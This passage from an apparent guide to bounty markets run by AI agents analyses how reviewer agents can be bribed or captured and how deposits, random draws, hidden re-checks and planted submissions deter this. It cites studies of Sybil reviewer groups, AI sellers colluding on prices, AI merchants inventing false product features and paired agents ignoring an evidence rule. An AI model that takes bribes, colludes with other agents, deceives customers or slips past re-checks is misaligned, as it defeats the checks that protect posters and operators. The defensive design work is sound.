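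Language models don't necessarily maximize money. Mao and colleagues note that traditional negotiation protocols assume rational, self-interested parties, whereas a language model may respond to persuasion, anchoring or the way an offer is framed. A reviewer might therefore accept a $2 bribe when its expected loss is $10, or refuse $500. An operator needs both the planted offers described earlier, to see what a particular reviewer does, and the formula, to estimate what the reviewer's owner could earn by replacing it with a more mercenary one.

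The formula also assumes that a bribe is worth the same to both sides, which is true of cash but not of computing time. Suppose a worker has spare capacity that would cost it $5 to share and would save the reviewer $40. With repayment, a 25% chance of exposure makes cash bribes unprofitable, but this trade remains attractive to both sides until the chance reaches 35%. An operator can allow for such bribes by aiming for a chance of exposure well above the calculated threshold.

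Gains outside the market can make the threshold useless. Suppose the worthless fix contains a backdoor into the firm's systems that is worth $5,000 to the worker, even if a re-check later exposes it. With repayment and a 10% chance of exposure, the worker can pay up to $5,055 for an approval. If the chance of exposure is 25%, the reviewer's deposit would need to be about $20,100 to prevent the deal. An operator should therefore base the deposit on the harm an approval could do, and high-stakes work may need more than one reviewer's approval.

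Finally, an agent may not treat its owner's loss as its own. The reviewer's owner usually supplies the $100 deposit, but the agent decides whether to accept the bribe. If the agent values the deposit at only a quarter of its real amount, it will accept a bribe of $2.50 instead of $10. The owner has a reason to correct this if it bears the loss, but Mao and colleagues warn that responsibility for an agent's actions can be unclear when different companies supply the model, the software and the tools.

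An operator can test for this by varying both the deposit and the chance of detection in its planted bribe offers. If the reviewer takes a $30 bribe as often with $1,000 at stake as with $100, a larger deposit won't deter it, though it may still persuade the owner to replace the reviewer.

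## Choosing reviewers who are independent of the parties

The price of a bribe matters only when the worker and the reviewer have different owners. A contract can check that they have different addresses but not that they have different owners, because anyone can create new addresses for free and in secret. An operator therefore needs evidence from outside the contract, such as an identity check or records of the payments that funded each account.

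### What ERC-8004's registries prove

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft Ethereum standard that gives agents public identities and track records, so an operator might look there for reviewers. It proposes three registries, each a public list kept by a smart contract.

| Registry | What it records | What an entry proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An agent's number, its owner's address and a link to a file describing it | Whoever holds the owner's key controls the entry | Who that is, and whether the agent works |
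| Reputation | Scores that other addresses give the agent | Some address posted that score | Whether the two ever dealt with each other |
| Validation | A validator's score for a particular piece of work | The named validator gave that score | Whether the validator is independent |

In the deployed version, any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorized operators. An owner who wants to praise their own agent only has to fund a new wallet and post from it.

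The validation registry in Ethereum's *erc 8004* standard comes closest to bounty review. But under a later revision, the owner or operator of the agent being checked requests the validation and chooses the validator, and a party under review should not choose its own reviewer. The standard leaves the validator's pay and penalties to the service that does the checking.

### Who writes the ratings

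In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch of the registries in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of which were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The study couldn't cover the validation registry because it had no confirmed deployment on these networks.

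Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet normally needs some of the network's own currency to pay transaction fees, which someone has to send. The researchers identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on, and grouped reviewers who traced back to the same source. They merged groups across networks if the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They then flagged the members of these groups as Sybil reviewers and recalculated every agent's score without them.

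| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Rated agents that kept some feedback | 1,312 | 954 | 3,770 |

The flagged shares are less certain than they look. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes the groups as "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is a better description than the "coordinated Sybil behavior" in the study's own summary. A cryptocurrency exchange sends withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers, whose wallets would then share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but don't say that they excluded exchanges, and they give no error rate for the grouping. Tracing funders back several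 steps makes this worse, because a source further back has more wallets downstream.

The behavior of some groups is much stronger evidence. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about 74% of all feedback on that network. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. The funding rule would have missed these wallets because it ignores wallets first funded by a contract. The method can therefore miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones.

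Coordination doesn't prove an intent to inflate scores, either. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BSC. A company that rates every agent automatically from many wallets could leave a similar pattern. The motive hardly matters to an operator choosing reviewers, because twenty accounts run by one company provide only one opinion.

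These ratings don't release money from escrow, and the study doesn't show that anyone paid for them. Many may not come from agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of the registries, found that ordinary wallets supply most of the feedback and that agents rarely rate one another. But the first study's results are still a good reason not to admit reviewers on the basis of their scores. At the median, one extra top rating lifts an agent's average above 90 out of 100, and posting it costs $0.0027 on Base.

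Counting only ratings that claim a proof of payment doesn't help. On Base, 92.6% of those came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The contract doesn't check the claim, so a reviewer can enter anything. An operator would have to find the payment and confirm it went to the rated agent before the rating appeared.

### Who nominates the reviewer

Whoever chooses the reviewer can choose a friend or another account they control. ERC-8183 lets the poster choose, while ERC-8004's validation registry leaves the choice to the agent whose work is under review. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum Magicians suggests that the two sides agree in advance on who decides, such as a group of voters or a third party they both trust. This prevents either side from imposing an account it controls, as long as the other side knows enough about the candidate to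 object.

Without that knowledge, a veto can make things worse. Suppose the worker secretly owns 20% of a large pool of reviewers. The operator draws five names, each side strikes one, and the operator picks at random from the remaining three. The worker strikes a reviewer it doesn't own, and the poster, which can't tell the accounts apart, strikes one at random. The worker's chance of getting its own reviewer rises from 20% to about 25%. An operator that offers vetoes should therefore tell both sides who owns each candidate and whom it has worked for.

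The operator can also nominate reviewers itself, which takes the choice away from both parties. But a briber could then pay the operator's staff, or whoever controls the selection software, so a published selection rule is safer than discretion.

### Drawing reviewers at random

With a random draw, a party that controls a share *s* of the pool gets its own reviewer with probability *s*. If three reviewers vote and the majority decides, the party needs at least two of them. In a large pool, the probability of this is

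3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³

With 20% of the pool, the party captures a single reviewer 20% of the time and a majority of three 10.4% of the time.

| Share of the pool | Captures a single reviewer | Captures a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% |

Three reviewers help a lot against a small owner, but they make capture more likely once one party has more than half the pool.

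Submitting junk can be worth it even with a 20% chance of drawing a friendly reviewer, because junk costs so little to produce. In the running example, a worker that controls a fifth of the reviewer pool gains $195 when it draws its own reviewer and loses $5 when it doesn't, for an average gain of $35 per attempt before any re-check. If two of three reviewers must approve, the average is still about $16. A worker that could earn $120 honestly has no reason to switch to junk, but one that can't do the job will keep trying. If a rejected worker also loses a $40 stake, the average gain with a single reviewer falls to $3. With a $60 stake, the worker loses an average of $13 per attempt.

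A worker that learns who the reviewer is before doing the work can submit junk when the draw picks its own account and do an honest job otherwise. It then makes 0.2 × $195 + 0.8 × $120 = $135 on average, more than the $120 from always being honest. The operator can remove this advantage by drawing the reviewer only after the worker has recorded a hash of its submission. Under ERC-8183, the poster fixes the reviewer's address at the start, so that address would have to belong to a contract that makes the draw later.

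Some other loopholes undermine the draw without enlarging anyone's share of the pool:

- **Repeated draws.** A worker that can withdraw and resubmit until it likes the result needs five draws on average to get its own reviewer.
- **Refusals.** If honest reviewers decline half of the jobs offered to them and the worker's accounts always accept, the worker's chance rises from 20% to 33%.
- **Counting identities.** On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of all agents registered under ERC-8004, and on Base they own 54.9%. If each registered agent had one ticket in the draw, those wallets would supply most of the reviewers.

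Some of the largest holders are platforms that register agents for customers, so the concentration doesn't prove that a few people control the agents. It still means an operator shouldn't treat each registration as a separate reviewer.

### Weighting the draw by deposits

An operator can instead make a reviewer's chance of selection proportional to its deposit. Splitting a deposit among several accounts then doesn't improve the owner's chance, because twenty accounts with $100 each have the same combined chance as one account with $2,000.

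Weighting the draw by deposit makes capture more expensive only if honest reviewers deposit more than the minimum. Suppose there are 20 honest reviewers and the minimum deposit is $100. Under an equal draw, a party needs five accounts, or $500, to hold 20% of the pool, however much the honest reviewers deposit. Under a weighted draw, the same share also takes $500 if every honest reviewer deposits the minimum, but $5,000 if they deposit $1,000 each.

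The drawback is that a rich party can buy a large share openly. Its only costs are the risk of losing the deposit and what the money could have earned elsewhere. Limiting each reviewer's share would help, but a party can avoid the limit by splitting its deposit among accounts that look independent.

Zhang and colleagues propose a limit on honest agents' exposure that doesn't rise when an attacker creates more accounts. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient. If the only links from honest agents to an attacker's group are two worth $10 each, honest agents have at most $20 at risk at a time, however many accounts the attacker creates behind those links. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, exposure stayed within the limit.

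The system decides which sellers an agent may pay, but an operator could use the same idea to limit how much work goes to a group of reviewers. This approach needs a starting set of honest agents, and an attacker who behaves well for long enough can earn more trust. The limit therefore protects much better against an attacker who relies on cheap accounts than against a patient one.

### Waiting periods and disclosure

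Making new reviewers wait before they can judge work stops a party from opening accounts for one particular job. It also ties up each account's deposit for longer. But a party can still open accounts in advance and use them once the wait is over.

Operators can also look at how much an account has done. Quicknode (2026), which runs a site for browsing ERC-8004 records, marks down feedback from wallets with little history. A rule that only counts transactions is easy to get around. Of the 80 coordinated wallets on Base, 56 had each made exactly eight transactions before they began posting scores. A history of paid work for customers with no link to the reviewer would be harder to fake, but the operator would then have to check that those customers are independent too.

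Operators can ask reviewers to disclose their owner, who funds them, and any financial connection with a poster or worker. A dishonest reviewer may lie, but the operator can act on the lie, which may be easier to prove than a bribe. Honest owners of several accounts can also declare them together. If one owner has 20 accounts and there are 20 independent reviewers, treating the owner's accounts as one entry cuts their combined chance of selection from one half to 1 in 21.

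Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 apply such a limit to groups with the same funder or verified identity, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to the whole group. But a shared origin doesn't prove shared ownership. In their data, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. An operator that counts all of those as one reviewer could exclude thousands of unrelated users, but counting them separately could admit the same user thousands of times. Operators should therefore ask for proof of ownership when reviewers share a funder, and can keep checking payment records after admitting them.

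### When a reputation can be dropped or sold

Reputation protects verdicts only if losing it harms the reviewer. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose past conduct attracts future business. The value of its reputation depends on how good its record is and how much evidence supports that record. At each point, the agent can keep working honestly, which takes effort, or cheat once, take part of the value entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Reputation is enough to keep the agent honest when the future income it would lose by cheating, plus the direct cost of starting again, exceeds what it would gain.

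A cheap new identity weakens this protection because the reviewer loses only the price of the account and the income it misses while rebuilding its track record. The reviewer in the previous section stood to lose $400 in future profits. If it can buy a new account for $13 and return to its usual volume of work after missing ten jobs at $4 each, it loses only $53. With a $100 deposit and a 10% chance of exposure, the smallest bribe worth taking falls from $50 to about $15. The reviewer may miss fewer than ten jobs if it can fake its new track record for a fraction of a cent per rating.

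A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat. A reviewer with a long record may get to judge a $5,000 bounty, and a worker with a worthless submission can offer it a much larger bribe than anyone would for a $200 one. An operator should therefore base the largest bounty a reviewer may judge on what the reviewer would lose if caught, instead of relying on its score. Gatta and colleagues show how a deposit can add to that loss, but warn that it also makes honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort the agent makes. Their model is theoretical, so an operator can use it to identify which quantities to estimate, but not to find their values in a real market.

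Selling an identity creates a similar problem. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token that keeps its ratings when the owner changes. A reviewer that plans to leave the market can sell its reputation to a buyer who will use it to sell approvals. Once the buyer has earned back the price, it has little reason to protect that reputation. An operator can respond by treating any transferred identity as a new reviewer.

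*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link an agent's identities across blockchains, uses a token that the owner can't transfer. This prevents an open sale, but the owner could still hand over the private key, and the blockchain would record no change. To tie a reputation to a person or company, the operator needs to know who is behind the account and be able to refuse them when they return under another name.

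### Copies of one model

Three reviewers can have unrelated owners and still run the same model, which checks on ownership won't reveal. They may then make the same mistakes, even though none of them has done anything wrong. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad submissions and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three misses only 2.8%. If they always miss the same submissions, the vote misses 10%, so paying for two extra reviewers doesn't catch any more bad submissions.

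Copies of a model may also respond alike to a bribe, so a worker could rent the same model, try hundreds of offers on it in private, and send the reviewers only the one that worked best. Copies can also cooperate without communicating. In the mutual-review experiments described earlier, both agents in a pair sometimes decided separately to ignore the rule on evidence.

An experiment on pricing suggests that whether mixing models reduces collusion depends on how different the models are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market without talking to each other. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

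| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model | 22% |
| The same model and a 14-billion-parameter one | 21% |
| A language model and a simple learning algorithm that had stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and the same algorithm, still learning | 8% |
| Three language models | 36% |
| Five language models | 3% |

Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly reduced the price. The pair took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the same model, but the larger model then led and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, a much simpler method that learns by trial and error, prevented stable cooperation. Having five sellers also prevented it, although three sellers reached a higher price than two.

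The agents in these experiments were competing sellers who didn't judge work or take bribes, so the percentages don't measure how often a mixed group of reviewers would collude. The main experiments also didn't pair language models from different makers, which is the mixture an operator would probably try first. The result for the two model sizes is still a warning that a different name or size doesn't guarantee different behavior.

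An operator can measure how often its reviewers make the same errors by giving them all the same 300 submissions that it knows are bad. If two reviewers each miss 30 and their errors are independent, they should have about 3 misses in common. If they have 20 in common, the second reviewer adds much less protection than its own error rate suggests. Some overlap is normal because a well-hidden fault can fool any reviewer. The operator should therefore compare pairs running the same model with pairs running different ones. It can repeat the comparison with planted bribes to see whether the wording that sways one reviewer also sways the other.

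## Paying reviewers and re-checking their verdicts

Some verdicts don't need a reviewer. If a task asks for a sorted list or the hash of a document, a program can redo the calculation and release the bounty only if the answers match, so there is no reviewer to bribe. An operator can use programs for those tasks and spend its money on reviewers for work that needs judgment.

### Work that a program can check

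In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with ERC-8183's reference escrow on a local test blockchain. The task was to compute the hash of one of four documents. They scripted every participant's actions, including those of a reviewer that approved wrong hashes, rejected correct ones or never responded. They compared an ordinary reviewer with two versions of a contract that recomputed the hash before paying.

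| Who can release the bounty | Wrong submissions paid | Correct submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that only the reviewer can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the worker can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

These counts show that recomputing the answer isn't enough to protect the worker. In the second arrangement, a reviewer could still withhold payment by never starting the check. The worker needs the right to start the check, and has to do so before the deadline passes and the poster takes its refund. The counts aren't misconduct rates, because the scripts fixed how often the reviewer misbehaved.

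Checking on the blockchain also costs more. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units of gas, the measure of computation that users pay for, while recomputing a hash used between 3 and 21 times as much. A strict program can also reject honest workers' answers over formatting. In 64 attempts at similar tasks, eight AI models got the right result every time, but nine answers didn't match the required format. A more lenient program recovered all nine without changing the hashes.

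A program can only check what can be written as a test, so it can't judge an illustration or a market report. For the $200 software fix, a program can confirm that the fault is gone but not that the new code is free of backdoors. The operator can use tests to reject fixes that don't work and have a reviewer check the ones that pass. A bribed reviewer then can't approve a fix that fails the tests, but can still approve one that contains a backdoor.

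### Who should pay the reviewer

The best evidence on paying people who inspect others comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions.

Under the rules, auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

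Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
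- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings would be repeated.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

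To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at some of the plants still under it. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the legal limit for particles from their boilers, but by the colleges' readings, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held within those firms, so it didn't come from hiring better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14%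 there.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no repeat measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors customers if they weren't assigned at random. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

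Higher pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Auditors received 21,000 rupees more under the new rules, but the researchers estimate that taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them.

### From pollution audits to bounty queues

An operator can copy the payment rules almost directly by taking $10 from every bounty into a pool, assigning the reviewer itself, and paying the same fee for an approval or a rejection. In ERC-8183's sample code, the poster names the reviewer, who earns a fee only for an approval.

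Re-checking software is easier than re-checking emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading could differ from the college's, but a submitted file stays the same, and its hash proves it. The second check can also happen before the worker is paid.

Other parts of the experiment apply less well to agent-run markets. Gujarat had only about 40 active audit firms, all certified, and a firm that lost its certificate couldn't quickly return under another name. Plants had to submit audits by law, whereas workers can move to a queue with laxer reviewers. The experiment also measured false reports, not bribes, and some auditors may have lied only to avoid the cost of measuring. The people running an audit firm feel a pay cut, while an AI reviewer may never learn that its owner earned less.

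### Fees, deposits and bonuses

The fee has to cover the cost of an honest review. If a review costs $4 in computing time, a reviewer paid $3 must either guess or lose money. A flat fee, paid whatever the verdict, removes the reviewer's reason to prefer approvals, but it doesn't make a bribe less attractive.

Paying reviewers above the market rate can deter bribery because they then have more to lose. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that better-paid officials are less corrupt if someone supervises them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

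Preventing bribery takes both higher fees and re-checks. A reviewer with a $100 deposit and 100 future jobs at a $4 profit each stands to lose $500 if exposed. With a 10% chance of exposure, it will accept a bribe of $50. A worker who could do the job honestly will pay up to $55 if it has to return the bounty when caught. Raising the fee by $1 per job lifts the reviewer's minimum to $60, which prevents the deal. A worker who can't do the job will pay up to $175, and stopping that bribe would take a raise of $12.50 per job. Without re-checks, no raise would help, because the reviewer would risk nothing.

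A deposit gives the reviewer something to lose that the operator doesn't have to pay for. Sun and colleagues derive a condition for a single reviewer with no future work at stake. It matches the earlier bribe calculation, so a $75 gain and a 10% chance of exposure require a $750 deposit. If the worker also has to return the $200, a $550 deposit is enough, or $1,750 if the worker can't do the job. Their result assumes a separate deposit for each job, so a reviewer handling ten jobs at once needs ten deposits.

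Large deposits cost honest reviewers money. If a reviewer could earn 10% a year on its money, tying up $550 for a week costs it about $1. It can also lose the deposit through an honest mistake. Suppose 10% of submissions are bad, the reviewer misses a tenth of those, and the operator re-checks 10% of approvals. The reviewer then loses $550 once in 1,000 jobs on average, or 55 cents per job. If it catches only a third of bad work, it loses $3.67 per job, more than a third of its fee. The operator can use the forfeited deposits to raise everyone's fee, which repays the average honest reviewer for these losses but still penalizes those who make more mistakes than most.

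Bonuses for accuracy work better against laziness than against bribes. If fees varied in the same proportions as in Gujarat, a $10 average fee would become about $11.70 for the most accurate half of reviewers, $8.90 for the next quarter and $7.80 for the rest. A reviewer who sold one verdict in a hundred would barely change rank, and a $30 bribe is worth more than the $3.90 per-job gap between the top and bottom fees.

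Accuracy is also hard to define when the work is a matter of opinion. Sun and colleagues had AI models judge 120 answers that people had already scored. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72 answers that people had scored below the cut-off and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 at or above it. The larger Qwen3.6 Plus wrongly approved 16 but withheld approval from 25 of the good answers, more than half. A bonus based only on wrongful approvals would still favor Qwen3.6 Plus. The operator therefore has to count both kinds of mistake, and include enough bad submissions that approving everything doesn't earn a bonus.

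### Pay that a briber cannot see

A briber usually has to guess how much a reviewer will accept. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) propose making that guess harder by giving reviewers different amounts to lose and telling each one only its own terms. A worker offering a bribe must then choose between an expensive offer that every reviewer would accept and a cheaper one that some will refuse.

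Suppose a worker who could do the $200 job honestly can make one offer to an assigned reviewer. By submitting junk, the worker makes $75 more than it would from honest work if the reviewer approves, and $125 less if the reviewer rejects. If every reviewer's minimum bribe is $75, cheating doesn't pay. The operator can get the same result if only 37.5% of reviewers have that minimum and the rest would accept almost nothing. A $75 offer still uses up the whole gain. A $1 offer works 62.5% of the time, but the average gain of about $47 is cancelled by an average loss of about $47 from refusals. This mix lowers the average minimum bribe from $75 to $28.

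In general, if cheating successfully gains the worker *π* and an honest verdict costs the cheater *k*, the hard-to-bribe group must make up a share *π* ÷ *k* of the reviewers, here 75 ÷ 200. Spreading the minimums out saves even more. In the 2017 version of the paper, the cheapest arrangement gives a share

(*k* − *π*) ÷ (*k* − *m*)

of reviewers a minimum bribe of *m* or less, for every *m* from zero to *π*. In the example, this brings the average minimum down to about $16.

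The method works only if reviewers can't prove their terms to a briber, so the operator can't vary a deposit that anyone can see on the blockchain. It can vary the re-check rate instead. With a $100 deposit and no repayment, a $75 minimum requires a 75% chance of exposure. Re-checking 75% of approvals from 37.5% of reviewers, and none from the others, means re-checking 28% of approvals overall. The operator should tell reviewers their rates in unsigned messages, since a reviewer could show a signed one to a worker as proof. In practice, it would also re-check the other reviewers occasionally, because some workers will offer bribes even when bribery doesn't pay.

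Haggling is a bigger problem, because a worker who can offer $1 first and raise it to $75 after a refusal never suffers the $125 loss. If the cheap reviewers accept its first offer, the worker gains about $47 on average. Ortner and Chassang find that random pay can still help under other forms of bargaining, but this simple two-group version would fail.

Random pay can also backfire when reviewers already differ in how reluctant they are to take a bribe. Random pay helps if most reviewers are only slightly reluctant and their numbers keep falling as reluctance rises. Equal pay works better if greater reluctance is more common than slight reluctance throughout the relevant range. For cases in between, the paper's rule of thumb is that some variation in pay will help if a briber's best offer under equal pay is no more than half of *k*, here $100. An operator can roughly estimate that best offer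 by planting offers of different sizes.

The operator can also use the rejections it already records to decide how often to re-check each reviewer. Suppose it re-checks three groups of reviewers at 5%, 20% and 35%, assigns them similar work, and finds that they reject 4%, 9% and 16% of submissions. The outer two groups have the same average re-check rate as the middle group, but they reject 10% on average, compared with 9%. Moving a few reviewers from the middle group to the outer two, in equal numbers, should therefore reduce cheating. This calculation assumes that reviewers don't reject good work by mistake. Comparing total rejections before and after a reform is much less informative, because they can fall either when workers cheat less or when reviewers take more bribes.

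In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. An operator could likewise place a few of its own reviewers among the others, so that a worker offering a bribe can't know whether it will reach one of them.

### Penalties based on complaints

For subjective work, complaints may be almost the only evidence the operator has. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They studied AI merchants that invent product features to win sales, not bribed reviewers, but the operator faces a similar problem. It sees how many customers complain without knowing which complaints are justified.

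Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which affects its sales and slowly recovers over time. After each round, the platform lowers it by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, and *c* sets the overall severity. The term with *λ* makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, because the model assumes that their customers are less likely to notice a false claim. In the simulation, *τ* was about 7.5%, so a merchant with 5% complaints lost nothing. *λ* was about 3.6, so at the same complaint rate above the limit, a merchant with a perfect reputation lost about 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

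The researchers built markets of 30 merchants from real product catalogs, with checkable features and simulated complaints, and ran the markets with four models, all at least a generation old. Telling the merchants to be honest did little, since 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were still false. The new penalty protected customers better than the alternatives with every model, and it did not reduce honest merchants' sales. A strong flat penalty reduced those sales by 9%, and removing the forgiven margin from the new penalty reduced them by 11%.

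Customers benefited partly because dishonest merchants sold less. The penalty alone hardly changed how often the merchants lied. They lied less only when the software also followed a drop in their reputation with a note saying that their last change to the listing had hurt them and that they should reverse it. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

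Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The control merchants received a neutral note of similar length, but no group got the instruction to reverse its last change without also suffering the penalty, so the merchants may simply have followed the instruction. So a lost bonus or deposit may not change a reviewer agent's behavior unless its owner feeds the loss back to it.

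A forgiven margin would also suit reviewers, who make honest mistakes, but a corrupt reviewer could exploit it. If honest reviewers draw complaints on 5% of verdicts and the operator forgives 7.5%, a reviewer can sell a few verdicts in every hundred without a penalty. The margin should therefore cover ordinary errors but never a proven bribe. Rivals can also file false complaints, and the study leaves collusion among merchants to future work.

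### How often to re-check

Re-checks need to be random. If an operator re-checks every tenth approval, a reviewer that keeps count can safely sell the other nine. The operator should decide whether to re-check an approval after the reviewer has committed to its verdict, using a random number that neither the reviewer nor the worker can predict or influence. The worker gets paid at once unless the approval is selected, in which case the $200 bounty stays in escrow until the re-check is finished. The operator can then take back the bounty from a cheating worker without delaying most payments.

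More valuable tasks need more frequent re-checks if the reviewer's deposit stays the same. The table assumes that honest work costs 40% of the bounty, junk costs $5, the deposit is $100, and a worker who is caught loses the bounty. Each re-check costs 5% of the bounty and always finds the fault.

| Bounty | Rate that deters a worker who could do the job | Cost per approval | Rate that deters a worker who can't | Cost per approval |
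|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | $0.25 | 30% | $0.75 |
| $200 | 25% | $2.50 | 65% | $6.50 |
| $1,000 | 36% | $18 | 90% | $45 |
| $5,000 | 39% | $98 | 98% | $245 |

Requiring a deposit of half the bounty would keep the first rate between 25% and 27% for the larger tasks. If re-checkers find only half the faults, the operator has to double the rates, which is impossible where a rate is already above 50%.

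An operator can't know in advance which workers can do a job, but it can use the higher rate for accounts with no record of good work. If a fifth of approvals on $200 tasks go to such accounts, re-checking 65% of those and 25% of the rest costs an average of $3.30 per approval. Every task should still have some chance of being re-checked. If the operator re-checks only bounties of $500 or more, bribers will concentrate on bounties just below $500.

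A poster can also bribe a reviewer to reject a submission or to let the job expire without a verdict, so the operator should re-check a sample of rejected and expired jobs too. This costs little because these jobs are less common than accepted ones. If reviewers reject 9% of submissions, re-checking a tenth of the rejections at $10 each adds about 9 cents per submission.

### Who re-checks the re-checkers

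A re-checker can take bribes too, and may be offered more than the first reviewer was. When the draw selects a bad approval for re-checking, the reviewer could lose its $100 deposit and the worker its $200 payment, so together they would pay up to $300 for a second approval. If the re-checker faces a 25% chance of exposure, it would need $1,200 at stake to refuse that bribe.

A cheaper option is to keep the submitter and the first reviewer from finding the re-checker. The operator can send the re-checker the submission as an ordinary review job, without the first verdict or the first reviewer's name, so that even the re-checker can't tell it is a second review. If the two verdicts differ, the operator's own staff examine the work.

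In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they never competed for the audits they were checking. Duflo and colleagues treated the colleges' readings as the truth, but an operator can't safely treat re-checkers' verdicts that way when the re-checkers may be offered $300.

Another layer of re-checkers would have the same problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical answer by David Rahman, in which the principal secretly makes a change and sees whether the monitor reports it. In a bounty queue, the operator can give re-checkers planted submissions whose correct verdicts it already knows. Some should be good, to catch re-checkers that find fault with everything. If one re-check job in ten is planted and the operator re-checks 10% of approvals at $10 each, the planted jobs add about 11 cents per approval, plus the cost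 of preparing them.

Even with planted jobs, posters and workers still have to rely on the operator, whose staff choose the jobs and decide the right answers. Once the operator stops using planted submissions, it can publish them with their answers and the re-checkers' verdicts so that outsiders can look for mistakes or favoritism.

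## Using a panel of voters without letting votes be bought

An operator can put disputed verdicts to a vote if it doesn't want its own staff to make the final decision. Some blockchain systems already do this. A panel votes on a question, such as whether a software fix works, and the system treats the majority's answer as the truth. The contract that holds the money can't verify which voters were honest, so it pays the ones who voted with the majority.

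### Paying voters for agreeing

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. If two strangers have to meet in New York tomorrow and can't discuss it, the most common choice is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, applied this idea to questions of fact in a proposal called SchellingCoin. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) explains that coin holders vote in secret on a question such as whether it rained in Paris this morning. Voters in the majority gain 10% of their coins, and the others lose 10%. Each voter expects the rest to tell the truth because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

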